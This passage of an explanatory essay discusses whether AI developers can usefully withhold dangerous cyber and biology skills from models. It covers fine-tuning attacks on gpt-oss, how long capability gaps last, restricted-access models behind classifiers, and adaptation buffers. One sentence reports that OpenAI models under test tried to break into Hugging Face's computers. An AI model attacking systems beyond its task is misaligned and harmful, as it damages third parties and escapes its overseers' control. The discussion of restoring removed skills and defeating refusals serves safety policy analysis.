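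The study is also weaker evidence about data filtering than its budget suggests. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. But the experimenters did not try one of the most obvious repairs, which is to train the model on the filtered documents, and they acknowledge that further pretraining on such text might have added more than reinforcement learning did.

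In a comparison, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores whose developers had not reduced the biology data in the same way. This suggests that using half as much biology text had little effect, although the models also differed in other ways. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the effect of a strict filter that removes nearly everything on a subject.

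OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either area. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help with creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might do better, partly because their tests used small training sets and simple scaffolding. The conclusion also applies only to a model from 2025, and Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continues.

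### How long a gap can last

A withheld skill stays out of reach only until people can get it some other way. The simple model below is an illustration, not a published forecast:

duration of the gap = the shorter of (time to repair the model) and (time until an unrestricted rival has the skill)

A developer might publish the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones, but with one dangerous skill withheld. The gap closes when someone restores the skill and shares the resulting model, or when another developer releases an equally good open model that has the skill.

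In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If open models keep to that schedule and their developers withhold nothing, a rival will have the skill after about four months. The repair times below are invented:

| State of the withheld skill | Time to repair | Time until a rival has it | Duration of the gap |
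|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in the model | 1 week | 4 months | 1 week |
| Missing, but the text is easy to find | 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |
| Missing, and the text is scarce | 1 year | 4 months | 4 months |
| Missing, and nobody can restore it | Never | 4 months | 4 months |

Increasing the time it takes to repair the model from a week to four months makes the gap about 17 times longer. Increasing it beyond a year adds nothing, because by then people can use the rival's model instead. After that, the developer can prolong the gap only if its rivals withhold the skill too.

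Another open model may also have closed the gap before the release. On most of the biology tests for gpt-oss, another open model already scored about as well, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but every developer can use it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. They therefore recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing models.

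The four-month figure is an average on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. An open model can be only a few months behind and still be considerably weaker than the current best. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 158.2.

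The lag also varies by skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skill at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking.

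Even within cybersecurity, open models lag further behind in some skills than in others. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

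Kimi K3 came closer on a simulated company network, where it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it has the skill, although not reliably. As with Opus 5, skill at building difficult exploits seems to lag behind skill at attacking weakly defended networks. A developer might therefore gain more than four months by withholding the ability to build difficult exploits, but less by withholding the simpler skill.

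Any of these lags could change. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the unusually large advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' skills, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

### Restricting access to a skill that is present

A developer that keeps its weights closed can leave the skill in the model and control who uses it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, has the same weights as the public Claude Fable 5 but runs without the relevant safeguards. Only a small number of vetted partners can use it, beginning with organisations that defend critical software.

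According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when a classifier flags a request. On subjects that don't trigger the classifiers, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. The company has therefore given the public and its partners different capabilities without training two models. It says the cyber safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break.

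Giving partners access to the skill has a clear advantage over removing it, because they can use it to find and fix flaws. The developer can also loosen or tighten access as it learns how people use the model. With filtering, it would have to decide before pretraining what to remove, and live with any mistakes.

The disadvantage of restricting access is that someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 would get its cyber skill immediately, while a thief who took a filtered model would still have to find data and restore the missing skill. Restricted access therefore depends more on the company's security, and it isn't an option for an open-weight release. A developer worried about theft could use both methods, for instance by filtering out the most dangerous biology and restricting access to cyber skill, which defenders need.

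Restricted access also means that the developer decides who counts as a defender. A large software company may qualify while a small hospital with outdated computers does not, although the hospital may need more help. Defenders with access can protect the hospital by fixing software it uses, but only if the hospital installs the updates.

### The case for a temporary gap

Even a gap that closes in months can stop casual users, as long as no repaired copy is easy to find. Refusal training gives weaker protection against these users. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a casual user can download one instead of making it.

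Withholding a skill may also prevent accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test tried to break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models that were bad at building exploits would have been less able to do this. The cost of restoring the skill matters little in such cases because nobody is trying to restore it. But ordinary customers could restore it by mistake. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for harmless work in science or security may also improve its dangerous skills.

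The main strategic benefit of withholding a skill is time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner observes that the cost of building a model at a given level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches that level. The first model that could help a novice attack a power grid might need a world-class computing cluster, but a few years later a laptop with a good graphics chip might be enough. Epoch has found that models that fit on consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year or less, which supports the general trend.

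Toner concludes that trying to keep such a skill away from everyone indefinitely would fail, and would require increasingly intrusive controls as the number of people to watch grew. She proposes treating the time before a skill spreads as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Society could prepare for cyberattacks by helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. It could prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. She offers these as examples, not as expert recommendations.

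Preparation can also start earlier. Toner recommends better forecasting of dangerous skills as well as limited efforts to delay their spread. To see how the two combine, suppose a hospital network needs 12 months to replace its most vulnerable software. The time it spends exposed is:

exposed time = time the defence takes − advance warning − duration of the gap

With no warning and a one-week gap, the network is exposed for nearly the whole year. A four-month gap reduces this to eight months, and adding three months of warning reduces it to five. The gap is useful even though it ends before the defence is ready. But if the attackers need only one chance, five months of exposure may be nearly as bad as twelve.

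One such warning came in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced automated protection but no human defenders. A misconfigured router also gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result didn't show that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

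The value of the warning depends on how defenders use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that adaptation is a crucial complement to measures that modify what AI systems can do. If nobody improves the defences in the meantime, a developer that withholds a skill only postpones the harm.

### The case against relying on one

A temporary gap protects least against the people who may be most dangerous. Governments and well-organised criminal groups can hire specialists, collect data and wait. They may also be able to get the skill elsewhere, such as from human experts.

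This objection is weaker for closed models, because each attacker has to get past the same company's checks. The gpt-oss study also shows that expertise and money don't always produce the desired skill, although its attackers started with a weak model and later attackers will start with better ones.

Withholding a skill also takes it away from defenders. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same work as finding it to attack, and studying dangerous viruses helps people make vaccines. The loss matters most if the defence depends on the skill. People can stockpile masks without the dangerous knowledge, so a delay helps even if nobody has it. Finding flaws in millions of lines of code may depend heavily on the withheld skill. AISI describes the lag of open models as preparation time specifically for defenders with access to the best closed systems. If every developer removed the cyber skill,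 defenders would lose that head start, because they would be waiting for the same skill as attackers.

Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated and replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

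Both points can be true of different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, while most hospitals depend on suppliers and slow updates. Even fast updates may come too late. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, another open model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per exploit. Giving everyone the same skill at the same time therefore favours whoever can act on it first, which supports giving defenders early access.

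Finally, a withheld skill can give false assurance. gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, and anyone who took that score for ignorance would have badly misjudged the model. A real gap can also mislead people who still rely on it after a rival has released a model with the same skill. Toner acknowledges that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no time to adapt. A developer can guard against some of this by publishing the recovery cost it measured, the kind of attacker it assumed and the date of the test, and by repeating the test when better open models or fine-tuning methods appear.
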